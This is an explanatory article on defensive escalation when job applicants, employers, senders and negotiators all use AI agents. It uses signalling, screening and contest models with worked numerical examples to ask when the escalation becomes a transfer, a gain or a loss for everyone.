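# Escalation between personal AI agents in job applications, spam filtering and negotiation

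## What it means for both sides to use AI agents

People now use AI software to write job applications, sales messages and offers, and the recipients use AI software to rank, filter and answer them. Each side has good reason to do so, given what the other is doing. Economists and computer scientists have begun to ask what happens when both sides use these tools. The tools may save everybody time, shift an advantage from one side to the other, or cancel each other's benefits and leave both sides paying for them.

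In job applications, each side responds to the other's automation with more of its own. An applicant uses ChatGPT to work a job post's keywords into a résumé. The employer, with more applications than its staff can read, buys software that ranks them. The applicant hears nothing and pays for a service that finds vacancies and applies to them automatically. The employer adds an automated video interview, some candidates use AI to cheat in it, and the employer adds a test of memory or pattern recognition before the interview. The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report, describes all of these moves, though not at a single company. It also reports that Katie Tanner, a human resources consultant in Utah, received 400 applications within twelve hours of advertising a remote job on LinkedIn, and had more than 1,200 when she took the post down a few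 days later. *Robots screening robots* (Stoller, 2026) put the share of candidates using AI at over half and the share of companies screening with it at nearly 90%.

### Agents, principals and defensive escalation

An AI agent is AI software that writes, screens, negotiates or decides for someone, with or without that person's approval of each step. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Both terms come from law. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a human agent agrees to act for the principal's benefit and under the principal's control. Applied to software, the terms still mean acting for someone, but they no longer imply that the agent has agreed to do so.

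Writers differ on how independent software has to be to count as an agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on markets with AI agents, use "agent" only for systems that pursue a goal without someone supervising every intermediate step. A chatbot that summarises an uploaded document would not qualify. But the chapter also describes an "advisory" use of agents, such as helping an applicant tailor a résumé to each job, as well as a "direct" use in which the agent does the whole task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent more broadly, as any software system that contains an AI model and takes actions in an environment. *Delegation Rights* (2026) lists drafting messages and filling in forms among the things an agent does inside a user's account.

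The broad reading, which includes agents that need a person's approval as well as those that act alone, is more useful for studying escalation because the receiver's position is much the same in both cases. An employer who reads a polished letter cannot tell whether the applicant weighed every sentence or never read it, and either way the polish is poor evidence of effort. Autonomy matters mainly for volume, because an agent that applies by itself is not limited by how many times a person can press "send".

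Defensive escalation means adopting or strengthening an AI agent because the other side, or a rival, has one. Jeremy Schifeling, a career coach quoted in The Star, describes students who feel they have "no choice but to up the ante" with paid tools, and he expects recruiters to respond in kind. A scientist who uses AI to correct prose in a second language is not escalating defensively, because the help would be useful even if nobody else used AI. Usage figures don't separate these two motives, and neither does the phrase "arms race", which *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, defines as "rapid, adversarial iteration to apply a common technology to opposing purposes". Sometimes one company supplies both sides. According to an account that OpenAI published, the job site Indeed launched Career Scout, an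 agent for job seekers, and Talent Scout, an agent for employers, within a few months of each other.

### Who imposes costs on whom

In both job applications and spam, a sender wants attention from a receiver, who wants to give it only to worthwhile senders but cannot see their quality. A signal is something a sender does that gives the receiver information about that quality. For example, a letter that discusses the employer's own products suggests real interest if writing it takes an evening that a half-interested applicant would not spend. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) credited Michael Spence, who shared its economics prize that year, with showing when such actions, which take effort or money, convey information. Screening is the receiver's procedure for choosing among senders, such as a keyword search followed by an interview. Economists often use the word more narrowly,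 for arrangements that make people sort themselves. The Academy's example, from the work of Joseph Stiglitz, is an insurer that offers a lower premium to customers who accept a higher deductible.

Senders and filters burden each other, as they have in email since the 1990s. When messages take little effort to write, senders can shift work onto receivers, who have more to read. This eventually leads to congestion, meaning more messages than receivers can evaluate properly. Recruiters now handle roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021 (Axios, 2026), although AI may not account for the whole increase. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received more submissions than it could handle in 2023 and temporarily stopped accepting them. Filters in turn burden senders, including honest ones. Cawley (2026), in *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*, reported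 a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted to having turned away real candidates they mistook for AI.

When a buyer and seller bargain over a price, they are dividing a surplus, which is what the parties gain from a transaction after their costs. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £100 for a bicycle and the seller would accept £60. At a price of £80, each has a surplus of £20, and the total is £40. If the buyer gets a clever AI agent that brings the price down to £70, £10 of surplus moves from the seller to the buyer, and the total is still £40 before the cost of the agent. The seller then gets an equally clever agent, and the price returns to £80. If each agent costs £5 to run, each party ends with £15 instead of £20. The agents may also hold out too long and lose the sale, in which case the whole surplus is lost.

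Shahidi and colleagues give a reason to expect more bargaining of this kind. People settle partly because their time is scarce, whereas an AI agent is limited by computing power, so it can start early, run many negotiations at once and keep going. In their example, an agent begins haggling in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. A person or another agent has to answer all those messages. Axios' *The web's bot-versus-bot future* predicts that sellers' software will change prices by the microsecond and separately for each customer, and that buyers' software will respond. It expects a great deal of this activity to consume money and energy without improving the deal for either side. Shahidi and colleagues also expect some agents to help consumers avoid contracts that suit them badly, which would reduce the profits firms now make from those mistakes.

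Senders also compete with one another for scarce attention, so one applicant's AI agent leaves other applicants worse off. Suppose two equally qualified people want the same job, which is worth 100 to each of them. Without AI, each has a 50% chance of getting it and an expected surplus of 50. Using an AI agent takes time and computing worth 10, and it raises the user's chance to 80% if the rival has none. If both use one, each has a 50% chance again. The table uses these invented figures, and each cell gives the applicant's expected surplus followed by the rival's.

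| | Rival without AI | Rival with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant without AI | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| Applicant with AI | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

Both using AI is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing only their own choice. An applicant who gave up AI while the other kept using it would drop from 40 to 20. Both using AI is also the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a best choice whatever the other does, but both end up worse off making it than if both had held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells the story behind the name, in which two robbers are held in separate cells. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, but both fare worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

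However, not every equilibrium is a dilemma. If the AI agent also saved each applicant writing time worth 15, both would still adopt it, and both would end up with 55, up from 50. The two cases look the same from outside, because in both everyone uses AI and no one can stop alone without losing out.

A job application can belong to two of these structures at once, since the applicant faces both the employer's filter and the other applicants. The dilemma is harder to establish between applicant and employer than between two applicants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the players' payoffs need not match or even be comparable, but each player must prefer mutual restraint to mutual use. An employer that used to read hundreds of résumés by hand may well prefer AI on both sides to AI on neither. If so, the employer is not in a dilemma, and any harm falls on the applicants.

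### Baselines, transfers and losses

"Worse for everyone" has a definite meaning only when compared with a baseline. The three possible baselines are a market with no AI, one where only one side uses AI (for example, applicants write with ChatGPT and the employer still reads by hand), and one where both sides already use AI. The third is the right comparison for judging an upgrade or a new rule.

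An outcome is a loss for everyone if every party's surplus is lower than in a given baseline. It is a transfer if some parties gain and others lose, whatever happens to total surplus. It is a gain if at least one party is better off and nobody is worse off.

The example of the two applicants shows how much the result depends on the starting point of the comparison. When the first applicant adopts AI, the payoffs go from 50 and 50 to 70 and 20. When the second adopts it too, they go to 40 and 40. Each step helps the person who takes it and hurts the other, but both end up with less than they had before either used AI. A study that starts from one-sided AI use and measures whether the other side benefits from catching up will therefore tend to find that it does, even if both sides were better off before either used AI.

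The result also depends on whose surplus is counted. If the 10 that each applicant pays were a subscription fee, most of it would be income for the software company, so the applicants' loss would partly be a transfer. The receiver's gains and losses count too. Suppose the time-saving agents leave the two applicants 5 better off each but leave the employer 12 worse off because of extra sorting. The total then falls by 2. Figures from one side cannot show whether the total rose or fell. According to The Star, Chipotle's chief executive told a conference that an AI tool for screening and scheduling had cut the company's hiring time by 75%. That is a saving for the employer, but the effect on applicants is unknown.

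Some losses fall on one side and benefit nobody. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, count welfare as the value of the matches an employer makes minus what applicants spend on inflating their application materials. They show that two hiring rules can select the same people even though only one makes applicants spend anything on inflating their materials. An employer that cares only about whom it hires has no reason of its own to switch to the other rule. In some of their cases, applicants spend nearly as much as getting the job is worth.

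Gains are just as possible. Schneier on Security points out that wealthy people have always been able to hire help with résumés and letters, and that AI extends this help to others. Schneier and Sanders welcome this as long as applicants do not lie about who they are or what they have done. It is plainly an improvement for applicants who could never afford an editor. Compared with a world without AI, it may still be a transfer, with the job going to one of them instead of to someone who paid for help, but many people would consider that fair. Software can also reduce the number of applications. LinkedIn says that a feature showing premium subscribers how well they match a job post reduced their applications to poorly matched jobs by 10%.

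### What each kind of evidence can show

A theoretical model like Qian and Yu's can show that a loss is possible and which assumption produces it, but it cannot measure the loss in any actual labour market. Qian and Yu assume that, among applicants with the same visible record, skill at producing impressive materials is unrelated to skill at the job. They acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker writers and weaker applicants most, which would violate that assumption.

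Experiments are much better at isolating a cause. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven AI models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, and nine of those models then scored the letters. Each candidate's letters differed only in which model wrote them, so any difference in score came from the writing. In the worst pairing, the choice of model alone pushed about 8% of strong candidates behind weaker ones. This helps some applicants at the expense of others, with some loss to an employer who ends up with the weaker person. The baseline was a market where everyone already used the same AI model, so the result doesn't show whether applicants were better off before AI. Nobody in the experiment got or lost a job, or changed tools in response to the scores.

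*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) uses records of 106,714 jobs on Freelancer.com, where real people had their own money at stake, from before and after the introduction of an AI tool for writing cover letters. It finds no discernible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, an award or a completed project, and describes its interpretation of the welfare effects as preliminary. Employers could rely on freelancers' work histories, which first-time job seekers do not have. The stable hiring rates also do not show whether the same people got the work, or how many hours unsuccessful bidders spent on their bids.

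Surveys can capture costs that no platform records, but they depend on respondents' memory and on who commissioned the questions. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) summarises a poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers by Greenhouse, a hiring-software company. More than half said their organisations had added an extra human interview, and about two-fifths said AI interviews had helped them spot strong candidates they might otherwise have missed. The same poll therefore found a cost and a benefit, but they have no common unit, so the net effect can't be calculated. The 90% in Cawley's headline also needs careful reading, because it is a share of recruiters and could be true even if each of them had wrongly rejected only one person.

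Case reports help explain how an escalation unfolds, but they seldom include a baseline, so they are poor evidence of how common escalation is. Tanner expected many applicants because the job was remote and required only three years' experience, and nobody knows how many of the 1,200 would have applied without AI.

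## Theory: when cheap writing stops applications from informing

Employers hire on what Spence, in *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (1981), called "imperfect indicators" of ability. AI makes one of those indicators, a well-written application, much easier to produce. The application can still be informative, depending on which applicants save the most effort and whether the employer can ask applicants for more.

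### Spence's model

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education as its example of a signal. Kurlat and Scheuer, who extend the model, write that in its usual form education is pure waste but is harder for less productive workers to get. An employer can therefore learn from a qualification that teaches nothing useful, as long as the people it wants find the qualification easier to get than others do. Economists call this difference in difficulty the single-crossing condition.

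The same reasoning applies to tailoring, meaning how closely an application fits the job post. Suppose an interview is worth 4 units of effort to any applicant, and each point of tailoring takes able applicants 1 unit and weak ones 3. The employer interviews everyone whose letter reaches a required level. If that level is 1 point, weak applicants spend 3 units on something worth 4, so everyone complies and the employer learns nothing. If it is 2, weak applicants would have to spend 6 units and give up, while able ones spend 2 and gain 2. Any level above 4/3 and up to 4 separates able applicants from weak ones, but above 4 even able applicants drop out.

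An equilibrium is separating when able and weak applicants send different signals, and pooling when they send the same one. In this example, the lowest signal level that separates them is just above 1.33, and each able applicant spends 1.33 in money or time to reach it. That spending is lost, because tailoring a letter makes nobody better at the job.

Now suppose AI cuts the effort per unit of tailoring tenfold, to 0.1 for able applicants and 0.3 for weak ones. Weak applicants will tailor up to a level of 13.3 before giving up, so the employer has to ask for slightly more than that. Able applicants put in 0.1 for each of about 13.3 units, for a total of about 1.33, the same as before. The letters are ten times as elaborate, but the same people get interviews and no applicant is better or worse off.

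The total effort able applicants need to stand out is always 4 times the ratio of their effort per unit of writing to that of weak applicants. If AI helps weak writers more and brings the effort per unit to 0.1 for able applicants and 0.15 for weak ones, standing out takes 2.67, twice as much as before. If AI helps able applicants more and the figures become 0.05 and 0.3, it takes only 0.67. If AI makes the two figures equal, able applicants can't stand out, because weak applicants will match any letter that able ones are willing to write.

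Separation can also fail when able applicants keep their full cost advantage. Suppose quality cannot exceed 10, because a one-page letter that already answers every line of the job post has no room for improvement. If each unit of quality costs able applicants 0.1 and weak applicants 0.3, a perfect letter costs a weak applicant 3, which is less than the interview is worth. To deter weak applicants, the employer would have to require a quality of 13.3, which is above the maximum. For cover letters, this limit seems at least as serious a threat as equal costs, and it gives employers a reason to move to longer or harder tasks.

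When letters stop separating able applicants from weak ones, weak applicants can gain at the expense of able applicants and the employer. Suppose 25 of 100 applicants are able, and the employer has 25 interviews to give. While letters separate the two groups, each able applicant gains 2.67 and each weak one gains nothing, for a total of about 67. If AI then makes letters take both groups the same effort, the employer may as well drop them and draw names at random. Everyone then has a 25% chance of an interview worth 4, an average gain of 1. The applicants' total rises to 100 because nobody spends effort on tailoring, but each able applicant's gain falls from 2.67 to 1, and the employer meets about six able people instead of 25. If the employer still demands letters, the saved effort is lost too.

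### Muddled information

In Spence's model, applicants differ only in ability, which determines how much effort a letter takes them. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) let people differ both in their "natural action", what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their "gaming ability", how easily they can improve on it. A strong letter may come from a strong candidate who barely uses AI or from a mediocre one who uses it well, and an employer who sees only the letter cannot tell which. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, letters become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action. Frankel and Kartik also show that adding observers can leave the existing ones less informed, because candidates have more reason to game a profile that a hundred recruiters read than one that a single recruiter reads.

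Their follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), works out how much weight an evaluator should give to such data. Write η for the natural action, γ for gaming ability and β for the weight that the evaluator puts on the application. The applicant then submits

x = η + mβγ,

where m measures how easy the data are to manipulate. More weight leads to more gaming, and people with high γ respond most. If everybody inflated by the same amount, the evaluator could simply subtract it. The damage comes from the differences.

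As a numerical example, suppose that quality and gaming ability are unrelated, and that at full weight (β = 1) inflation varies across applicants exactly as much as quality does. The employer's error is the average squared mistake divided by the variance of quality, so ignoring the letters gives an error of 1. Taking the letters at face value also gives an error of 1, so it is no more accurate than ignoring them. If the employer keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest applications, the weight settles at 0.68 and the error at 0.32. A weight of 0.59 would reduce the error further, to 0.29, because applicants would have less reason to game.

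The employer will find it hard to stick to a weight of 0.59. Once the more honest letters arrive, the data justify 0.74, and the employer is tempted to use it. Competition adds to the temptation, because a firm that deliberately underuses information puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. Frankel and Kartik make this point about banks and credit scores, and conclude that a better outcome may take government intervention or collusion. The gain from restraint is also modest in this example, about a tenth of the remaining error.

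All this assumes that gaming ability is useless in the job. In a 2020 presentation of the paper, Frankel and Kartik note that the advice reverses if gaming ability is what the evaluator wants. An employer hiring people to work with AI all day might reasonably put more weight on a letter that shows skill with AI.

Computer scientists study the same problem as "strategic classification", in which people spend money or effort to change the inputs to a decision rule. One defence is to keep the rule secret, and another is to design it to withstand gaming. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) compared the two in a field experiment. When participants knew how the scoring worked, the rule designed to withstand gaming beat standard ones by 13% on average. Publishing an ordinary rule reduced its predictive performance by 23%, while moving from a secret ordinary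 rule to a published robust one reduced performance by about 8%. The rules were linear and used only a few variables, unlike an AI system that reads free text.

### Screening when skill at manipulation varies

Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, which leaves open whether an employer could make the letter informative again with a cleverer procedure, such as a hurdle, a choice of hurdles or a partly random decision. Qian and Yu allow all of these.

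Each applicant in their model has an observable quality z, which summarises credentials and work history, a latent quality x, which the employer cares about but cannot see, and a manipulation ability θ, which is useless in the job. The employer announces a hiring rule, and each applicant then submits a report r, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. Getting the job is worth 1, and the report costs

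c((r − x)₊ / θ).

The plus sign means that the bracket counts as zero when r is below x, so a truthful or modest report carries no penalty. The penalty for exaggeration rises at an increasing rate as r moves further above x, and it is smaller for people with high θ.

In the simple case where c squares its argument, an applicant will exaggerate until the cost reaches 1, at r = x + θ. The table compares two groups of applicants with identical CVs, one with a latent quality of 8 and the other with 3. Its figures are invented, and it assumes that manipulation ability is spread evenly over each range.

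| Range of manipulation ability | Highest report, latent quality 3 | Highest report, latent quality 8 | Effect of a hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 4 to 5 | 9 to 10 | A hurdle of 6 separates the groups, and the better group pays nothing |
| 100 to 101 | 103 to 104 | 108 to 109 | A hurdle just above 104 separates them, but costs the better group about 0.9 each |
| 1 to 101 | 4 to 104 | 9 to 109 | A hurdle anywhere from 9 to 104 lets the better group through only 5 percentage points more often |

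In the second row, everyone has become much better at manipulation. Reports still separate the groups, but the effort this takes uses up nearly the whole value of the job. In the third row, people differ widely in their ability to manipulate, and the hurdle mostly selects good manipulators because the five-point head start in quality is small compared with the hundred-point range in ability.

Qian and Yu prove that no other rule does much better. If two applicants have the same CV and the weaker one is the better manipulator, the stronger one can't have a much higher chance of the job, because the weaker one would copy the stronger one's report. The gap in their chances can be at most c(x), where x is the difference in their latent quality divided by the difference in their manipulation ability. As manipulation ability spreads out and latent quality does not, this limit shrinks towards zero.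 The best rule then approaches hiring on observable quality alone, which Qian and Yu call "strategic feature collapse". The theorem requires that, among people with the same CV, the share whose manipulation ability falls within any fixed distance of one another also shrinks towards zero.

This result differs from the tailoring example, where making tailoring ten times easier for everyone did no harm, because ability helps applicants differently in the two models. In the tailoring example, ability reduces the effort each unit of tailoring takes, so the advantage grows with the length of the letter. In Qian and Yu's model, ability gives a head start of fixed size. A tool that multiplied everyone's θ by ten would favour nobody, but it would also multiply the gaps between people by ten and make reports less informative. Which model fits better depends on whether able people also gain more from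 each further round of work with the AI or only start with a better draft.

Hiring on CVs alone disadvantages applicants with little on their CVs. Relying on CVs is also consistent with the finding from Freelancer.com that hiring rates held steady where employers could see past work. Qian and Yu propose a two-track rule to recover some of the information that reports used to provide. The employer hires applicants whose CVs are above a cut-off without a report. Some applicants below the cut-off may submit one, and the employer raises the cut-off slightly to make room for those who succeed.

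The second track relies on an upper limit to manipulation ability. In the third row of the table, nobody with a latent quality of 3 would go beyond 104, so a hurdle of 105 shuts out that whole group. The only applicants who clear it have a latent quality of 8 and a manipulation ability of at least 97. Everyone admitted is therefore good, but they are only 4% of the better group, and each gives up more than nine-tenths of what the job is worth. For some cost functions, the employer does better by adding a lower hurdle that gives those who clear it only a chance of the job.

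As applicants' manipulation ability varies more, the two-track rule captures almost all the benefit that any use of reports could achieve, but that benefit is small. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, hiring half the applicants on CVs alone produces a welfare of 1.375, and an employer who could see latent quality directly would reach about 1.76. The two-track rule adds roughly 0.01 divided by the spread in manipulation ability, or about 0.001 when the spread is 10. If manipulation ability has no upper limit, no gain of that size remains. An employer would also need to know how much the best available AI can inflate a report, which changes with every new model.

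### Why employers may keep asking

In Qian and Yu's model, employers have no reason of their own to drop a report that has stopped helping them. Suppose the CV already settles whom the employer wants, everyone's manipulation ability lies between 1,000 and 1,010, and the employer still demands a report of 1,000 from the applicants with the best CVs. With the squared cost, complying uses up between 96% and 99% of the value of the job for an applicant whose latent quality is between 3 and 8. All the applicants who face the demand comply, so it doesn't change who gets hired.

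The result holds only if manipulation becomes easier for everyone faster than people's abilities diverge. The model also gives the employer no reason to either keep or drop the report, so in practice something outside the model must determine which happens. Having to pay staff to read the reports is a reason to drop them, but software that reads them for almost nothing removes that reason. AI on the receiving side can therefore prolong a useless requirement.

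### When skill with AI goes with skill at the job

The collapse result requires that applicants' skill at manipulation be independent of their latent quality. Qian and Yu defend this assumption with the example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect their skill at surgery. The assumption is much less convincing for a copywriter or a data analyst, whose work draws on the same skills as a good application.

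According to Frankel and Kartik's equation, the letter becomes a measure of gaming ability as inflation comes to dominate, so it is informative only to the extent that gaming ability is correlated with quality. If the correlation is zero, the letter is uninformative. If it is 0.5, the letter still accounts for a quarter of the variation in quality. If it is negative, polish can become a bad sign, because the most heavily inflated letters then tend to come from weaker applicants.

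Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, build their theory around this relationship. An applicant's pitch is the sum of effort, expertise, random noise and, once AI is available, a boost that differs from person to person. Everyone chooses the same effort in equilibrium, so the employer can subtract it and is left with the other three. AI makes the employer's judgement more accurate if the covariance between expertise and boost is high enough, meaning that experts gain sufficiently more from AI than non-experts do. Writing N, B and E for the variances of expertise, boost and noise, the covariance has to exceed

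N/(N + E) × (√(E² + B(N + E)) − E).

When all three variances equal 1, the threshold is about 0.37. The table shows how much of the variation in expertise the pitch explains in that case.

| Covariance of expertise and AI boost | Variation in expertise that the pitch explains |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 50% |
| −0.5 | 13% |
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.37 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 70% |

AI makes pitches more informative only if it helps experts more than others by a large enough margin, because differences in the boost also add noise. The required margin is smaller when pitches were noisy before AI. If pitches already revealed expertise perfectly, AI could not make them more informative.

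Accuracy can also rise if the covariance is so negative that experts stand out by their weak pitches. Cowgill and colleagues think this is unlikely, and their formula supports that view, since it requires the standard deviation of the boost to be more than twice that of expertise. Weak applicants would also then have a reason not to use the AI.

In the same model, when the covariance is zero, AI makes pitches vary more in quality, but the employer learns less from them. Quality varies less only when the covariance is below minus half the variance of the boost. Checking whether applications all start to look alike, a common test of whether AI is ruining them, may therefore be unreliable.

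Cowgill and colleagues cite an informal test by the science communicator Cleo Abram as an example of AI helping experts more. Abram and a trained artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E. Both improved with it, according to 3,000 raters, but the artist, who could write prompts about specific techniques and art history, improved more. The test compared only two people, and in Cowgill and colleagues' own experiments the estimated covariance was slightly negative overall. It was more clearly negative for senders from English-speaking countries and positive for those from elsewhere.

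Going by these estimates, independence is at best an approximation, and the direction of the error depends on who is applying. But the estimates don't directly test Qian and Yu's assumption, which is about what an employer still doesn't know after reading the CV. Cowgill and colleagues define expertise as having worked in the field, which a CV would normally show. A direct test would compare people with matching work histories, measure how well they do the job, and check whether the better ones also benefit more from using AI to apply.

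### Redesigned tests

Employers can influence this relationship because they choose what applicants have to produce. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models candidates who compete on a task and divide their effort between creative and mechanistic work. Creative effort, such as framing the problem or devising a new approach, produces more when the candidate is more able. Mechanistic effort, such as writing standard code or summarising documents, produces the same for everyone, and AI makes it more productive. The employer sees only the overall result.

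Candidates spend each hour on whichever kind of work adds most to their score. Suppose the first hour of creative work adds 10 points for the best candidate and 4 for the weakest, with diminishing returns after that. If mechanistic work adds at most 3 points an hour, everyone does some creative work and the better candidates score higher. If AI raises the mechanistic return to 8 points for every hour that anyone would put in, the weakest candidates stop doing creative work and pool, meaning that their scores no longer tell them apart, while the best still stand out. If the return reaches 12, nobody does any creative work, so everyone needs the same effort to reach a given score and luck determines the ranking. Complete pooling therefore begins once an hour of mechanistic work with AI adds more points than the best candidate's first hour of creative work.

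Qiu and colleagues therefore argue for redesigning tests instead of abandoning them. When a task rewards creative work more heavily, AI must be more capable before pooling begins. They suggest asking candidates to diagnose an unfamiliar system or reason about trade-offs under uncertainty. They also cite a Google pilot in which candidates debug a broken codebase with AI assistance and are judged on how they prompt the AI and check its work. Their other recommendation is to give larger rewards to the top candidates. In their model, competition leads the weakest candidates to add only mechanistic effort, and steeper rewards reduce the number who do this.

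The argument depends on AI not taking over creative work. Qiu and colleagues support that assumption with studies from 2023, including one of GPT-4, but AI has since taken on much of the work they would class as creative. An employer who redesigns a test around what AI cannot do may have to redesign it again within months. The Google format looks more durable because it treats skill with AI as part of the job. The threshold can also move if using AI changes people's skills. If people learn from working with AI, able candidates become more productive and pooling starts later, but if they lose skills by relying on it, pooling starts sooner.

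Qiu and colleagues test the model on 28 machine-learning competitions held on Kaggle between 2010 and 2021. They used a language model to count creative and mechanistic techniques in about 1,500 public scripts by contestants. Contestants whom Kaggle ranked as experts used at least 50% more creative techniques than the others and about the same number of mechanistic ones, and they scored roughly 4% higher. Both the sample and the measure of ability are imperfect, because only about 3% of entries came with public code and Kaggle's ranking depends on how popular a contestant's shared code is. More importantly, all the competitions took place before ChatGPT, so they show that results separated able from less able contestants when AI was weak, but not whether pooling follows when AI is strong.

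## Theory: contests and crowding among AI users

Applicants can waste effort competing with one another even if employers learn a great deal from their applications. If two people each spend a weekend applying for the same job, only one of them gets it. Economists call this a contest, a competition in which rivals spend resources on a prize and don't get them back, whether or not they win.

### Two applicants and one job

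The most widely used model of a contest takes its name from Gordon Tullock, an economist who used it in 1980 to study lobbying. Each rival's chance of winning equals that rival's share of the total effort. If the first applicant puts in effort x₁ and the second x₂, the first wins with probability

x₁/(x₁ + x₂).

An applicant who works twice as hard as the other therefore wins two times in three. Luck also affects the result, which seems right for hiring.

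Suppose the job is worth V to each applicant, and a unit of effort costs the first c₁ and the second c₂. Both keep adding effort until one more unit costs as much as the extra chance of winning is worth. For the first applicant, this happens when Vx₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₁, and for the second when Vx₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂. Solving the two equations together gives the Nash equilibrium, in which each applicant spends

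Vc₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)²

and the first wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂). Both spend the same amount, but the one with the lower cost gets more effort for it. Each applicant's surplus works out at V times the square of their chance of winning.

The table uses a job worth 100 and an AI agent that cuts the cost of a unit of effort from 1 to 0.5. Each cell gives the first applicant's figure, then the second's.

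| | Effort | Spending | Chance of winning | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has AI | 25, 25 | 25, 25 | 50%, 50% | 25, 25 |
| Only the first has AI | 44.4, 22.2 | 22.2, 22.2 | 67%, 33% | 44.4, 11.1 |
| Both have AI | 50, 50 | 25, 25 | 50%, 50% | 25, 25 |

When both applicants have AI, effort is easier, so they produce twice as much of it as before. They still spend the same amount on it and have the same chance of getting the job, as in the tailoring example, where AI helped everyone equally.

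So far nobody is worse off than before AI. Now suppose the AI agent costs 5.

| | Second without AI | Second with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First without AI | 25, 25 | 11.1, 39.4 |
| First with AI | 39.4, 11.1 | 20, 20 |

Each applicant now does better by buying it, whatever the other does. If the other doesn't buy it, the applicant gets 39.4 by buying it instead of 25, and if the other does, 20 instead of 11.1. Both therefore buy it and end up with 20 each instead of 25, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

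The size of the loss depends on the AI agent's price. Below 13.9, both applicants buy the agent and each loses what it costs. Between 13.9 and 19.4, only one buys it, because the other would rather accept poor odds than pay. Above 19.4, neither buys it and both keep their 25. The two applicants together lose the most when the price is just under 13.9.

Extra rivals make it harder to go without AI. With three applicants and no AI, each nets 11.1. If two adopt AI, the third does best by putting in no effort at all, because the added chance of getting the job is never worth more than the effort. Total effort also rises with the number of applicants. Two equal rivals together put in effort worth half the job's value, and ten put in effort worth 90% of it. If the employer always chose the application with the most effort behind it, even two equal rivals would together put in effort worth the job's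 full value, on average.

### What removes the dilemma

A free AI agent removes the dilemma between the applicants, but neither gains from it, since each still ends with 25. The employer now has twice as much material to read.

Effort that is useful in itself can also remove the dilemma, but whether it does depends on who benefits. Suppose each unit of effort gives the applicant a benefit worth 0.2, perhaps because researching one employer helps with the next application. With AI, this benefit makes the net cost of a unit 0.3 instead of 0.5, so each applicant puts in 83 units instead of 50. Each still nets 25 before paying for the AI agent and 20 after, because the applicants compete away this benefit just as they compete away the savings from AI.

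If the employer benefits instead, the applicants still lose, but the combined payoff to applicants and employer may rise. AI increases the applicants' combined effort from 50 units to 100. If each extra unit is worth 0.3 to the employer, because candidates arrive better prepared, the employer gains 15 and the applicants lose 10, for a net gain of 5.

Both applicants are better off with AI if each benefits enough from the other's effort, because competition between them doesn't erase that benefit. For example, two programmers might publish their work samples as open code that both can use later. If each unit of effort is worth 0.2 to each of them, each nets 31.3 without AI and 36.7 with it, after paying the 5.

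A bigger prize also helps, but the applicants spend half of any increase competing for it. If AI makes the job itself worth more, its value therefore has to rise from 100 to 120 before they recover the 10 they pay for AI between them. A second vacancy would help far more, because with two jobs for two applicants, neither needs to compete.

### Fixed places and pre-doctoral researchers

Competition for PhD places is a contest in which the number of prizes barely changes from year to year. In economics, many people who want a PhD place at a leading university first spend about two years as a professor's research assistant, accepting low pay in the hope of a strong recommendation letter. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, models what happens to this arrangement when AI makes research assistants more productive.

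In the model, professors choose how much to invest in AI and how many assistants to hire. Assistants have high or low ability and choose high or low effort, but the professor can observe neither. The professor then sends a good or a bad letter to the admissions committees. Because the number of places is fixed, each good letter is less likely to lead to admission when there are more good letters. AI increases the number of good letters, so assistants may end up worse off even though they produce more. Wang compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each professor has reason to use AI but everyone would do better if all held back.

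A lower chance of admission per letter does not show that everyone is worse off. Suppose 400 assistants want 100 places, each worth 100. Without AI, 200 able assistants each put in effort worth 20 to get a good letter, which gives them a 50% chance of a place and a net gain of 30. The other 200 find the work too hard, so they don't try and gain nothing. With AI, all 400 get a good letter for effort worth 5, which gives each a 25% chance and a net gain of 20.

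In this example, each able assistant loses 10 and each of the others gains 20. The assistants' total surplus rises from 6,000 to 8,000, because 100 people get in either way and less effort goes into deciding which ones. The committees lose, because only half the people they admit are now able. The transfer among assistants and the worse selection are harms, but they don't make this a dilemma.

The assistants can all lose only if the cost of competing rises. Wang's assumptions make this difficult, because AI reduces the cost of high effort and there is no level above high. In the Tullock contest, applicants work more and so waste what AI saves them, but an assistant in Wang's model who already makes a high effort cannot work more. A model with many levels of effort would probably come closer to the outcome Wang describes.

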